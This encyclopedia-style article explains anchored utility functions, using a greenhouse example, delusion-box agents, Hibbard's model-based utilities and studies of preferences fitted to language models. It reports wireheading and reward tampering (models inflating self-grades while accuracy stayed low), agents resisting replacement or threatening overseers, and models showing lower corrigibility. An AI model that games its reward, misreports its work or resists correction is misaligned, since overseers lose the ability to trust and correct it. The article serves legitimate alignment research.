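# Anchored utility functions: tying an agent's goals to the actual world

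## What it means to anchor a utility function

An anchored utility function states an agent's goal so that only the actual world, judged by a standard set in advance, can satisfy it. The idea comes from decision theory and the study of artificial agents. An agent capable enough to pursue a goal may also be able to falsify its own evidence, meet the goal inside a simulation, or rewrite the goal as something easier. With an anchored utility function, none of these raises its score. Most of the known difficulties lie in building such an agent rather than in defining the function.

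### Agents, utilities and reward signals

In this literature, an agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions in response to them. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) gives the usual formal picture. At each time step, the agent sends an action to its environment and gets an observation back. Its history is all the actions and observations so far. The agent can't inspect the environment directly, so it has to infer from its history what produces its observations and what its actions do. The resulting account is its world model. Hibbard's agent adopts the program that best explains its history, balancing how probable the program makes that history against how plausible the program was beforehand. For example, a program that emits 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 gives the sequence 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that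 fits the sequence better replaces it, unless the new program was much less plausible beforehand.

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For a finite set of outcomes, one exists whenever the agent's preferences are complete (it prefers one of any two outcomes or is indifferent between them) and transitive (if it prefers x to y and y to z, it prefers x to z). When the agent knows what each option will lead to, only the order of the numbers matters. When it is unsure, their sizes matter too, because it compares options by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose a gardener can have 80 surviving plants for certain or take a gamble with equal chances of 90 and 70. If utility is the number of plants, both options have an expected utility of 80. If utility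 is the square of that number, the gamble has an expected utility of 6,500 and the certain option 6,400, so the gardener should gamble, even though both functions rank the possible numbers of plants in the same order.

A reward signal is a number that the agent receives at each step, usually from a program that measures success. Reinforcement learning trains agents to collect as much reward as they can. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent actually receives. Its running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks. The reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The designer wants diamonds in the goal area,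 but the agent is trained to maximize the number it receives.

### The definition

Write h for the agent's history so far, p for a plan, and w for a complete history of the world the agent is in: the plants, the people and the weather, and not merely the part that reaches its sensors. An agent with an anchored utility function picks the plan with the highest value of

V(p) = Σ P(w | h, p) × U₀(w)

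where the sum runs over every world history w that the agent considers possible. P(w | h, p) is the probability that things go as w describes, given what the agent has observed and the plan it adopts. U₀ is the utility function in force at time 0.

The probabilities should change whenever the evidence does. An agent that believed its seedlings were thriving and then finds blight will lower its estimate of the outcome, but it will use the same rule as before. The variable w does not range over worlds that the agent might create. A simulation that the agent runs is an event inside w, and U₀ gives it whatever value it gives to a computer doing arithmetic.

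The closest published formula to this one is in Hibbard's paper, which defines the utility of a history h as u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z), where q is the world model that the agent has learned and z is a possible history of that model's internal states. The agent cannot observe z, so it averages over the possibilities. Hibbard acknowledges that the designer must write the utility function before the agent has learned q, and so cannot know what the model's internal states will be. He proposes that the designer instead supply specifications, such as a person's name, a physical description and some photographs, for the agent to match to a structure in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. The definition above assumes that this matching has already been done.

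### A greenhouse and four plans

An agent looks after a greenhouse of 100 seedlings. A camera over the benches counts the plants and sends the agent the total, and the agent's memory holds a definition of a plant. The agent has time for one of four plans.

Under plan A, the agent tends the seedlings, 80 live, and the camera counts 80. Under plan B, it plays its camera a recording of a full greenhouse, so the camera counts 100, but only 10 seedlings live. Under plan C, it runs a simulation of a greenhouse in which 1,000 plants thrive, but only 10 real seedlings live and the camera counts 10. Under plan D, it rewrites its stored definition so that a pot counts as a plant. Only 10 seedlings live and the camera counts 10, but the new definition gives a score of 100 because there are 100 pots.

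Which plan is best depends on the utility function. The highest score in each column is in bold.

| Plan | Camera count | Plants anywhere, simulated ones included | Score by the definition stored at the end | Plants in this greenhouse by today's definition |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A. Tend the seedlings | 80 | 80 | 80 | **80** |
| B. Play a recording to the camera | **100** | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C. Run a simulated greenhouse | 10 | **1,010** | 10 | 10 |
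| D. Redefine "plant" | 10 | 10 | **100** | 10 |

The agent has the same accurate world model in every column. An agent that maximises the camera count correctly predicts that plan B kills 90 seedlings, so better information would not change its choice. More computing power makes the problem worse in the second column, where a simulation of a million plants would score higher than one of a thousand, and makes no difference in the last column.

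Only the last column is anchored. Its agent still needs the camera as evidence, and has a reason to keep the lens clean because a false count would lead it to water the wrong benches. An anchored definition can still be a bad one. If today's definition counts weeds as plants, the agent may fill the actual greenhouse with weeds.

### What the anchor has to fix

An anchor must tie the score to the world rather than to the signal. Plan B exploits the lack of such a tie. It is a case of wireheading, which means raising the signal meant to measure success without achieving that success. The word recalls experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. They fixed electrodes in rats' brains so that pressing a bar sent current to the reward centre. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues recount that the rats kept pressing even when it meant forgetting to eat and sleep. Ring and Orseau (2011),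 in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, applied the idea to artificial agents with the delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent choose its own observations. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, adds that the parallel with the rats is exact only for agents that have a reward signal.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) gives a short proof that an agent of that sort does best by tampering. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that some action is always available that sets the observed reward to 1, and that honest work earns at most r, which is less than 1. Let γ, at least 0 and below 1, be the factor by which the agent discounts each further step into the future. Tampering at every step is worth 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ), the most that any policy could earn. One step of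 honest work, followed by the best possible future, earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, however patient the agent is. On a scale where a camera count of 100 is worth 1, tending earns 0.8 and the recording earns 0.2 more. A more skilled agent would still gain by using the recording unless its tending were perfect.

Africa and Ting also ran a small experiment. They trained two language models of modest size, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks and had the models grade their own answers. When the grade served as the reward, Llama's reward for one-sentence summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside score as the reward, accuracy was about 0.20. The reward explains only part of the inflation, since models still overrated their summaries by about 0.55 when their grades did not affect the reward, compared with 0.92 when they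 did. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades, so an agent may do the work and still falsify the report. The tampering was very simple, since the model only had to supply a single number, and the result is weak evidence about what larger models would do with a signal that is harder to reach.

Africa and Ting use "wireheading" only for interference with the measurement, but Everitt, Hutter and colleagues note that others also use it for interference with the program that computes the reward. They call the first problem tampering with the reward function's input, as in plan B, and the second tampering with the reward function, which plan D closely resembles.

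An anchor must also pick out this world rather than a substitute. The agent that values plants anywhere cares about more than its camera's images and doesn't value recordings, but it lets 90 seedlings die because its utility function doesn't specify which plants count. Hibbard illustrates the missing distinction with his dogs. They are out of sight, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness by his mental model rather than by anything he can see or hear. When he watches a film, he treats its false observations as make-believe, and his models of make-believe worlds affect his motives very differently from his model of the real one. An anchored agent must make the same distinction. A designer who has reasons to value simulated plants or people can write them into U₀, but in plan C the agent values simulated plants without any designer having decided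 that it should.

Finally, anchoring requires the agent to score the future by the definition it holds now. If it uses whatever definition it will hold in the future, it has a reason to acquire one that is easy to satisfy. By its current definition, plan D merely creates a successor that looks after pots. This incentive does not depend on how the agent stores its definitions. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) starts from the observation that an agent that is part of its environment, and has actuators as versatile as arms and fingers, can in principle modify itself. Hibbard proves that, under some usual assumptions, an agent offered the chance to change its utility function will decline, which means it will also decline to correct a bad one.

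Fixing one of these faults doesn't fix the others. A utility function that refers to "plants anywhere" rules out the recording and the redefinition but still allows the simulation. One that refers to "the definition stored at the end" rules out the recording and the simulation but still allows the redefinition.

The phrase "anchored utility function" has no standard source, and the writers named here do not use it, but each of the following terms covers part of the definition. Hibbard writes of model-based utility functions, and others of utility over environment states; both terms emphasize the world rather than the signal the agent receives. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use "current-RF optimization" (RF is short for reward function) for a method, discussed by several earlier writers, in which the agent judges future outcomes by its present reward function. "External reference" and "pointers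 to value" concern how a goal comes to refer to something beyond the agent's own estimates, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the word "anchor" in that connection in 2001.

### Utility functions fitted to language models

The discussion so far has assumed that someone writes U₀ down. Nobody does this for a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chat assistants. Its makers adjust its numerical weights until it predicts text well, then adjust them further until it gives the sort of answers they want, and nothing in the result states what the system is to maximise. *AGI will have learnt utility functions*, an essay from the company Conjecture, contrasts systems that learn their values with the older picture of an agent built around a fixed utility function that no feedback can alter. One can still ask whether a trained model chooses as if it were maximising something,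 but that is a weaker question, and perhaps too weak. *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a forum essay on the many senses of the term, repeats the point that seemingly anything can trivially count as a utility maximiser. A utility function fitted to a model's choices is therefore useful only if it also predicts choices that were not used to fit it.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put 23 models to that test. They wrote 500 short outcomes, such as receiving a ceramic coffee mug or stopping an attempt to shut the model down, and showed them to the models in pairs, with the instruction to answer only "A" or "B". Each pair they tried went to a model 20 times, 10 in each order. To the resulting frequencies they fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x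 over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal means give a probability of one half, and the further μx lies above μy the closer the choice comes to certainty.

The fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of the held-out preferences of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, compared with 50.3% for a baseline that answered at random. Circular preferences (x over y, y over z, z over x) fell below 1% in the largest models. As models grew more capable, the fit improved and the value they put on a gamble came closer to the expected utility of its prizes. The utilities also had unwelcome features, such as exchange rates that valued lives in some countries above lives in others, although the models denied any such ranking when asked directly.

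Larger models scored lower on a measure of corrigibility, which here means willingness to accept large future changes to their preferences. This is only weak evidence about whether those preferences are anchored, because a developer can change them without the model's consent. When Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

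The paper concludes from this that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense. The Center for AI Safety, which led the work, goes further in its newsletter summary, *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, and describes the models as "optimizing for internally learned values".

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reply that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that coherent values should carry over to new cases. They took 100 of the original outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, ordered from least to most worth choosing, and compared every version with the same 30 statements. A model with coherent preferences should choose the outcome at least as often after each step up. On average, only 59.5% of the resulting curves met this standard, ranging from 10.1% for a base model with no further training to 80.1% for Claude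 Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. Larger models did not consistently do better. With reasoning off, the smallest GPT-5.4 model scored 25.3%, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%; reasoning raised these to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%.

The test is strict, since a single drop from 0.50 to 0.48 fails a curve. A statement's place on its ladder still helped to predict held-out choices for about 95% of the ladders. The models also understood the ladders, putting two rungs in the right order 97.3% of the time when they compared them directly. They seem to lean in a consistent direction rather than choose at random, but without keeping the strict order that a utility function requires.

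Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, accept that fitted utilities predict a model's choices but question whether they motivate it. They reproduced the procedure on seven models, with a mean accuracy of 94.4% on held-out choices. Then they set the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. If the fitted utilities were motives, a model should write better for an outcome it ranks high than for one it ranks low. Judges who could not see the promise preferred the work written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The judges could detect differences in quality, since work written after a plain exhortation to do well won 76.8% of its comparisons, and a promise to fund something harmful made the work worse.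 Of the criticisms, this is the most damaging to the hope of inferring a model's goals from its answers, though it leaves open whether the preferences affect behaviour other than writing quality.

Part of the difficulty is that these are stated preferences, a limitation that *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) singles out. Inferring a model's utility from its behavior instead requires knowing its beliefs. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) explains that the same choice can follow from different utilities under different beliefs. An agent that plays a recording to its camera may value the camera count, or it may value living plants and wrongly believe that the recording helps them. Asking the model means relying on stated preferences again, and even an excellent fit to those would leave the anchor undetermined, because the outcomes it chooses between are sentences.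 A model that picks "the seedlings live" over "the seedlings die" may value living plants, camera images of living plants, or simulated plants. It would give the same answer in each case, even though its choice among plans A, B and C would differ.

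## Valuing observations and valuing the world behind them

The greenhouse agent that maximises its camera count prefers playing the recording to tending the seedlings, even though it knows the seedlings will die. To see how far this fault extends, Ring and Orseau compared four agent designs, gave each the means to falsify its observations, and argued that three of them would do so. Hibbard proposed model-based utility functions in reply.

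### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations. Before observing anything, it gives each program a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so one extra bit halves the weight. It then discards any program whose output doesn't match what it observes. No real computer could carry out this calculation, but assuming an agent that can lets Ring and Orseau study what it would do if it reasoned without error.

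With h again standing for the agent's history, write ρ for its beliefs and u(h) for the utility of that history, a number from 0 to 1. The value of taking action a, and the value of a history, are then

V(h, a) = Σ ρ(o | h, a) × V(h, a, o)

V(h) = w × u(h) + max V(h, a)

The first line averages over the observations o that might follow the action. The second multiplies the utility of the present step by a weight w, which depends on how far ahead the step lies, and adds the value of the best next action. The agent takes the action with the highest V(h, a). The four agents differ only in u and w.

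The delusion box sits between the agent and the rest of the environment, which Ring and Orseau call the inner environment. An observation leaves the inner environment, the box runs a program on it, and the agent receives the output. Each of the agent's actions consists of a program for the box and an act in the inner environment. At the start, the box passes every observation through unchanged. The agent does not know in advance that it has a box, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to think it probably has one. In the greenhouse, the recorder is the box and the benches are part of the inner environment.

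According to *Delusion box*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users meant the rewards to teach it.

### Four agents

| Agent | Utility at each step | Steps that count | What it makes the box output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward it receives | The next m, equally | A reward of 1 |
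| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | All, each worth half the one before | The shortest sequence that meets the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 when it predicts its next observation, otherwise 0 | The next m, equally | A sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), which rises as its history rules out more programs | Only the step m ahead | Nothing, as a regular policy |

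The reward-seeking agent uses the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be that confidence, and let r̄ be the average reward the agent expects if it has a box and leaves it alone. Using the box gets the agent at least P per step, because the reward is 1 whenever the box is real. Leaving it alone gets at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even assuming full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If tending the greenhouse gives an average reward of 0.8, the threshold is about 0.83. Hibbard points out that the agent can bring P as close to 1 as it likes by exploring. Unlike Africa and Ting's proof, which treats tampering as an action known to be available, this argument also covers an agent that is still finding out whether it can tamper.

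The goal-seeking agent can need much less confidence before it uses the box. Its goal is a condition on its observations, and it prefers to meet it early. Suppose the goal is to see a camera count of 100. Honest work would take six steps, while the box could show that count in one. Each extra step halves the value of success, so the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2^(1−6), or about 3%.

The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because the world is complicated. A predictor makes roughly −log ρ(q) errors while learning an environment q, so it loses many points in an improbable, intricate environment and very few on a scripted sequence. Once the agent assigns more than half of its belief to environments that contain a box, it programs the box to show something predictable.

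The two agents that replace their ordinary observations can no longer see the world. The reward-seeking agent can overwrite only its reward and leave its other observations intact, so it still understands the world well even though it has become indifferent to it.

The knowledge-seeking agent wants a history that rules out as many programs as possible. A sequence it wrote itself does not help, because every environment containing a box would output that sequence. Only the inner environment can surprise the agent, so the agent keeps observing it. Ring and Orseau make this argument for a version of the agent that already knows which environment it is in. They expect the learning version to behave similarly, but claim only that it will not use the box consistently.

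They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. However, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which calls their version entropy-seeking, reports that it works badly in environments with an element of chance because noise distracts it. Static on a screen, for example, is always unpredictable but teaches the agent nothing. An alternative, the information-seeking agent, maximises the information it expects to gain about which environment it is in. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the knowledge-seeker's resistance to the box depends on the box being unable to generate random observations, so a box that could play static might attract it.

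A knowledge-seeking agent would also be of little use to a gardener, because it might learn as much from watching the seedlings die as from keeping them alive. Hibbard wants a remedy that works for agents whose designers chose their goals.

### Why a deluded agent still acts on the world

Ring and Orseau give a reason to doubt that an agent with a delusion box would be harmless, even though it has all the reward it could want. An immortal agent has nothing to lose by using the box, but a real agent's code is part of the world, and something in the world could alter it.

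They consider a simplified case in which the environment can replace the reward-seeking agent's program with a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action and makes the box output zero. The agent can set its reward to 1 while its original program is running, but the reward is 0 after the replacement. Maximising reward therefore means preserving the original program, so the best policy is the same as that of an agent built only to survive. In the greenhouse, the agent playing the recording would have a strong reason to avoid being switched off, even though it would no longer care about the plants.

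The other agents face a harder choice because the box keeps them from seeing danger. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first find a safe state, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. It might also pursue its goal honestly if that were less dangerous. The knowledge-seeking agent also has reason to survive, but survival alone does not satisfy it.

Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments", and don't give full theorems and proofs for most of them. The equivalence with the survival agent holds for an agent that already knows its environment and for only two possible programs.

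### The argument in premises

For the reward-seeking and goal-seeking agents, the case comes down to three premises:

1. The agent's utility depends only on its observations.
2. The agent can choose its observations.
3. The agent chooses the plan with the highest expected utility.

The agent will therefore choose the available observations with the highest utility, whatever the state of the world. The prediction-seeking agent is slightly different, because its utility depends on whether an observation matches its own forecast. But it still controls both the observation and the forecast, and neither has to contain any information about the inner environment.

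A designer could try to stop the agent from choosing its observations. A commenter on *Save the princess*, a forum post about AIXI, cites Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, which could act only on a chessboard and so could not have blackmailed its programmers however much computing power it had. The commenter adds that tampering may be improbable even when it is possible, since it may be harder than doing the work. Both points are fair, and the conclusion above applies only to agents that can reach their own inputs. Ring and Orseau anticipate this objection, arguing that an agent in the real world will usually have considerable control over its immediate surroundings. Even if the recorder is kept out of reach, the agent still has a reason to look for another one.

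The agents under discussion are ones that maximise expected utility, so that premise has to stay. Hibbard instead rejects the premise about what utility depends on.

### Scoring a hidden history

Hibbard's formula, u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z), assigns utility to possible histories z of the agent's world model q, most of which the agent never observes. Observations enter the calculation as evidence for one z or another. The work is done by the probabilities P(z | h, q), which Hibbard obtains from Bayes' theorem. With the history split into actions a and observations o,

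P(z | h, q) = P(o | z, a, q) × P(z | a, q) / P(o | a, q)

The agent's actions appear in both factors of the numerator. P(z | a, q) is the probability of a hidden history given what the agent did, before it looks at the results. P(o | z, a, q) is the probability of what the agent observed, given that history and those actions.

Suppose the greenhouse agent has played the recording and neglected the seedlings, and the camera count is now 100. For simplicity, we consider only two hidden histories. In one, 10 plants are alive. In the other, all 100 have survived the neglect, which the agent considers a one-in-a-thousand event.

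| Plants alive | Probability after neglect | Probability of a count of 100, recording included in the model | Probability of a count of 100, recording left out |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.999 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |

If the model includes the recording, a count of 100 was certain whether 10 or 100 plants are alive, so it is no evidence and the agent still expects about 10 living plants (10.09). If the model leaves the recording out and treats the camera as infallible, a count of 100 is impossible with 10 plants alive. The agent then concludes that the one-in-a-thousand event happened and expects 100 living plants.

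The agent chooses its plan before any of this happens, using the same model. Because that model includes the recording, the agent values plan B at 10 and tending the seedlings at 80. An agent could still go wrong if it noticed high counts whenever the recorder runs and concluded that the recorder is good for plants. It would then play the recording even though it wants the right thing.

Hibbard insists that a model-based utility function must draw on actions as well as observations, because an agent whose utility ignored its actions could not account for having blocked its own view. The knowledge-seeking agent also depends on including its actions, since it can predict its script only because its history includes writing it.

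### A specification for a model not yet learned

The more familiar the environment is, the more the designer can specify before the agent has learned q. Hibbard distinguishes three situations. In chess, the designer knows the environment completely and can program both the model and the utility in advance. In a wholly unknown environment, nobody can write a model-based utility function. The physical world falls between the two, because it is too complicated to program in advance but familiar enough for a designer to know that it contains people, businesses and crops. For this middle case, Hibbard proposes that the designer write descriptions for the agent to match.

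Up to some time M, the agent therefore follows a training utility that rewards learning about the environment. Hibbard suggests that the knowledge-seeking agent's utility could serve this purpose. The agent then switches to its mature utility function, whose descriptions it can now match to parts of its model. M need not be fixed in advance, because the agent can wait until its predictions are accurate enough. In many real settings it should keep learning after the switch, and which part of the model a description matches may then change.

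The environment in Hibbard's first example has three variables, s, r and v, each either true or false. The agent sees s and v but never r. At each step it guesses the value of r, scoring 1 if the guess is correct and 0 otherwise. The new value of r is the previous value of s, and the new value of v is the previous value of r. The new value of s is true when the previous r and v differed and false when they agreed, except that with probability 0.01 the result flips. The agent also has a delusion box, which lets it replace the two values it sees with any it chooses.

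The designer cannot refer to r by name, because the agent has not yet learned that r exists, so the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed". During training, the agent finds that the pair it sees usually repeats every seven steps. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to track a position in a cycle of seven. The agent also finds that if it uses the box for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes at the right place, so something behind the box must have tracked the position. The simplest explanation has one unseen variable, which matches the specification.

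Once it has learned this, the agent doesn't use the box. Behind the box, its guesses would be right half the time. Hibbard gives an accuracy of 0.99 for the agent that keeps watching, but under his own rules that agent could always be right, because r always equals the value of s one step earlier, which the agent has just seen. This correction strengthens his point, since it makes the advantage of watching larger. Accuracy drops to 0.99 after one step behind the box and falls towards 0.5 with each further step.

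In the second example, the agent can see the variable that matters, s, but has to predict its next value. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 if its guess at one step equals s at the next. It can be right on three of every four steps and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the box permanently on, it loses track of s and averages 0.5.

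A small change to this utility function reverses the agent's choice. If the agent scored 1 whenever its guess matched what it saw next, it would switch on the box, show itself its own guesses and score 1 every time. The world, the box and the agent's knowledge would be the same, but its utility would depend on its observation of s instead of s itself.

### What the examples establish

Both of Hibbard's agents avoid the box because they need to see in order to guess well. The agent's actions don't affect the environment in either example. The greenhouse agent has a further reason to avoid the recording, because the time spent on it means 70 fewer plants.

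Hibbard concedes that his reason for an agent to value true observations disappears in a deterministic environment, because an agent that had learned such an environment perfectly could predict it without observing it. He answers that our universe fundamentally involves chance, so no agent will be in that position. The concession also does little to weaken anchoring, which requires only that an agent gain nothing from false observations. For example, a greenhouse agent with perfect foresight could watch a recording all day and still water the right benches.

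Other limits are more serious. Hibbard states that he demonstrates his approach by examples and does not prove that any broad class of agents will avoid deluding themselves. His specifications are also unusually easy to match. The first example refers to the environment variable that the agent does not observe, and the second to the one that it does. Both descriptions identify a variable by how it connects to the agent's observations, and in each case exactly one variable fits. If none did, the specification would have no target, and if several did, it would be ambiguous. "A living plant" is much harder to find in a learned model, and Hibbard assumes that the agent has algorithms for finding it.

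The approach also inherits every error in the agent's model. Hibbard replies, in his 2013 note on wireheading, that an agent with a bad model will fail in much simpler ways. His example is someone who mistakes the pistol on the table for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while drying his hair. The reply is sound but incomplete, because that person wasn't looking for a pistol, whereas an agent comparing many plans will tend to pick the ones whose results its model overestimates. An error that makes the recorder look good for plants is therefore more likely to affect the agent's choice than one that makes the recorder look useless.

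### AIXI with a utility function

Anja Heinisch approached the same problem from the side of AIXI. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, imagines an AIXI that receives a reward whenever a man called Bob presses a button. A clever enough agent will see that it need not further Bob's goals. It can threaten him, deceive him or have someone more compliant take his place. Moving the reward into a box of electronics only changes what the agent has to tamper with. (Value reinforcement learning, a different remedy, would treat Bob's button as evidence about what he wants.)

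Her remedy is to remove the reward and give the agent a utility function over whole histories. An answering post by Alex Mennen goes a step further. Leaving out the choice of later actions, the three agents rank their plans by

AIXI: Σ (sum of rewards in h) × ξ(h)

Heinisch: Σ U(h) × ξ(h)

Mennen: Σ U(q, a) × 2^−ℓ(q)

Here ξ(h) is the total weight of the programs that would produce the history h. The first two sums run over possible histories, and the third runs over programs q and the histories they produce in response to the actions a.

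Heinisch describes her version as strictly harder to specify than a reward and strictly safer for the same reason. It is harder because the designer has to know the utility function in advance. Any reward scheme is a special case of it, since U(h) could add up the rewards in h.

Mennen objects in *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions* that U(h) still depends only on what the agent sees and does. A designer could penalise actions that look like tampering, but the agent would exploit any form of tampering the penalties missed. He proposes scoring the agent's actions and the program that the world is running, because together they determine everything that happens, seen or unseen. The idea is close to Hibbard's, except that Hibbard's agent adopts only the most probable model, while Mennen's keeps every program and counts each in proportion to its weight.

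Heinisch replied that Mennen's utility function can be converted into the form of hers. The conversion averages U(q, a) over all the programs q that could have produced a given history h, weighting each program by 2^−ℓ(q). The result is a function of h alone, and an agent that maximises it chooses the same actions. She came to prefer Mennen's form anyway, partly because the conversion involves dividing by an uncomputable quantity.

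The equivalence shows that Hibbard rejects only the assumption that the utility function rates observations by how good they look. His u(h) is still a function of the agent's history, as anything an agent calculates must be. In his formula, and in the averaged version of Mennen's, the agent uses its history to estimate the state of the world and then rates that state.

Heinisch also objected that Mennen's formula prevents wireheading only if the designer can say which combinations of program and action contain a delusion box, which she thought restated the original problem. In her later post, *Save the princess*, she proves that an agent with a "well-specified" utility function will not build a box for the sake of the delusion, but the proof assumes that the designer has already identified every environment in which the box could exist. Her example of a bad specification is a designer who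 wants the agent to rescue a damsel in distress and assigns values to the observations that would go with a rescue. The agent is much more likely to save a princess by playing *Super Mario* than to rescue a real person.

She is right that the proof assumes most of what it sets out to show, but a designer may not need a list of delusion boxes. If U(q, a) counts living plants in the world that q describes, then a world with a recorder and dead plants scores badly because the plants are dead, whether or not anyone has recognised the recorder as a delusion box. The designer then has to find plants in an arbitrary program. Heinisch acknowledges that recognising and describing the patterns people value is "the really hard question", and Hibbard assumes an answer to it.

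### The objection that an agent has only sensory data

A commenter on Heinisch's first post doubted that this approach could work, because a machine would have only its sensors to distinguish real utility from apparent utility. If a full greenhouse and a recording of one look the same to an agent, it may seem that no utility function could make the agent prefer the real greenhouse.

The objection conflates uncertainty about whether the plants are alive with indifference to whether they are. Every agent, including a person, has this uncertainty. Indifference is a property of an agent's utility function, and it shows in what the agent does about its uncertainty.

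Suppose the agent did not install a recording but thinks there is a 30% chance that someone else did. The camera count is 100. If the count is accurate, 100 plants will live. If it is false, only 10 will. The agent can send a cart to inspect the benches, which takes time and means losing 5 plants. If the cart finds neglected seedlings, the agent can save another 50.

An agent that values living plants expects 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73 if it does nothing and 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 55 = 83 if it sends the cart, so it sends the cart. An agent that values the camera count has the same sensory data and beliefs, but its count is already 100, so it can gain nothing by looking.

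If no inspection could expose a forgery, the agent would be stuck at 73 and might be badly wrong. It would still refuse to install such a forgery itself, because it would know what the forgery would do when it made the decision. Robert Nozick's thought experiment of the experience machine, a device that supplies any experience one likes, relies on the same feature, since people decide whether to enter while they still know what the machine is.

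Another commenter on Heinisch's post argued that it makes no difference whether the number a machine computes is called a reward or a utility, because the machine acts to raise that number and will alter the computation if it can. But the agent uses the number to compare predicted outcomes. If it predicts a future in which a tampered register displays a huge number but there are only 10 plants, it rates that future by its present utility function, as one with 10 plants. This answer assumes that the agent will keep judging by its present utility function, and whether it will is a question about self-modification. The answer also describes an ideal agent, and a machine trained by reinforcement may not compare outcomes in this way at all. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, surveyed the proposed remedies and concluded that wireheading remains unsolved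 for rational, self-improving optimisers above a certain capacity.

A better version of the objection appears in the comments on *Save the princess*. An agent selects its world models for how well they predict its observations. If the real world is more complicated than any model the agent can consider, all of its models are approximations, and this selection doesn't favour those that are accurate about the things its utility function refers to. For example, a model could predict every camera image correctly and still be wrong about the plants.

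How much this matters depends on whether the error could ever show up in an observation. "The recorder keeps plants alive" and "the recorder fools the camera" predict the same count while the recorder is running, but they differ on what the camera will show after the recorder stops and on how much water the benches use. An agent can tell them apart by testing these predictions, much as Hibbard's agent discovered the hidden variable by switching its box on and off. If two models agree about every observation the agent could ever make, the agent has no evidence for choosing between them and relies on its prior weights. Those weights favour the shorter program, which may have the wrong number of plants in it.

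## Whether contact with reality is worth having

An agent that counts living plants turns down the recording because its utility function gives a recording no value, but that doesn't explain why anyone should want such an agent. If people valued nothing but their own experiences, a designer acting for them could settle for a convincing appearance of whatever they enjoy. Philosophers have argued about whether people value anything else, mostly through one thought experiment.

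### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagines neuropsychologists who can give a person any experience by stimulating the brain. The customer floats in a tank with electrodes attached and believes she is writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years she comes out briefly to choose her next two years of experiences, and while she is inside she doesn't know she is there. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs to stay out to look after them. Nozick asks whether the reader would plug in for life.

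His target is the family of theories on which only how a life feels from the inside makes it good or bad for the person living it. The best known is hedonism, which counts only pleasure and pain. Against such theories the argument runs:

1. If only experience matters to how well a life goes, then the life with the better experiences is the better life.
2. A life in the machine has better experiences than an ordinary life.
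3. A life in the machine is not better than an ordinary life.

It follows that something besides experience matters. The second premise is true by stipulation, so the dispute is about the third. The main evidence for it is that people say they would refuse to plug in, but that doesn't prove the premise. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out, most people value wealth, yet it doesn't follow that people who don't are mistaken. The article favors treating the argument as an inference to the best explanation, on which so many people care about reality for its own sake because it is worth caring about. Read this way, the argument fails if something else explains the refusals better.

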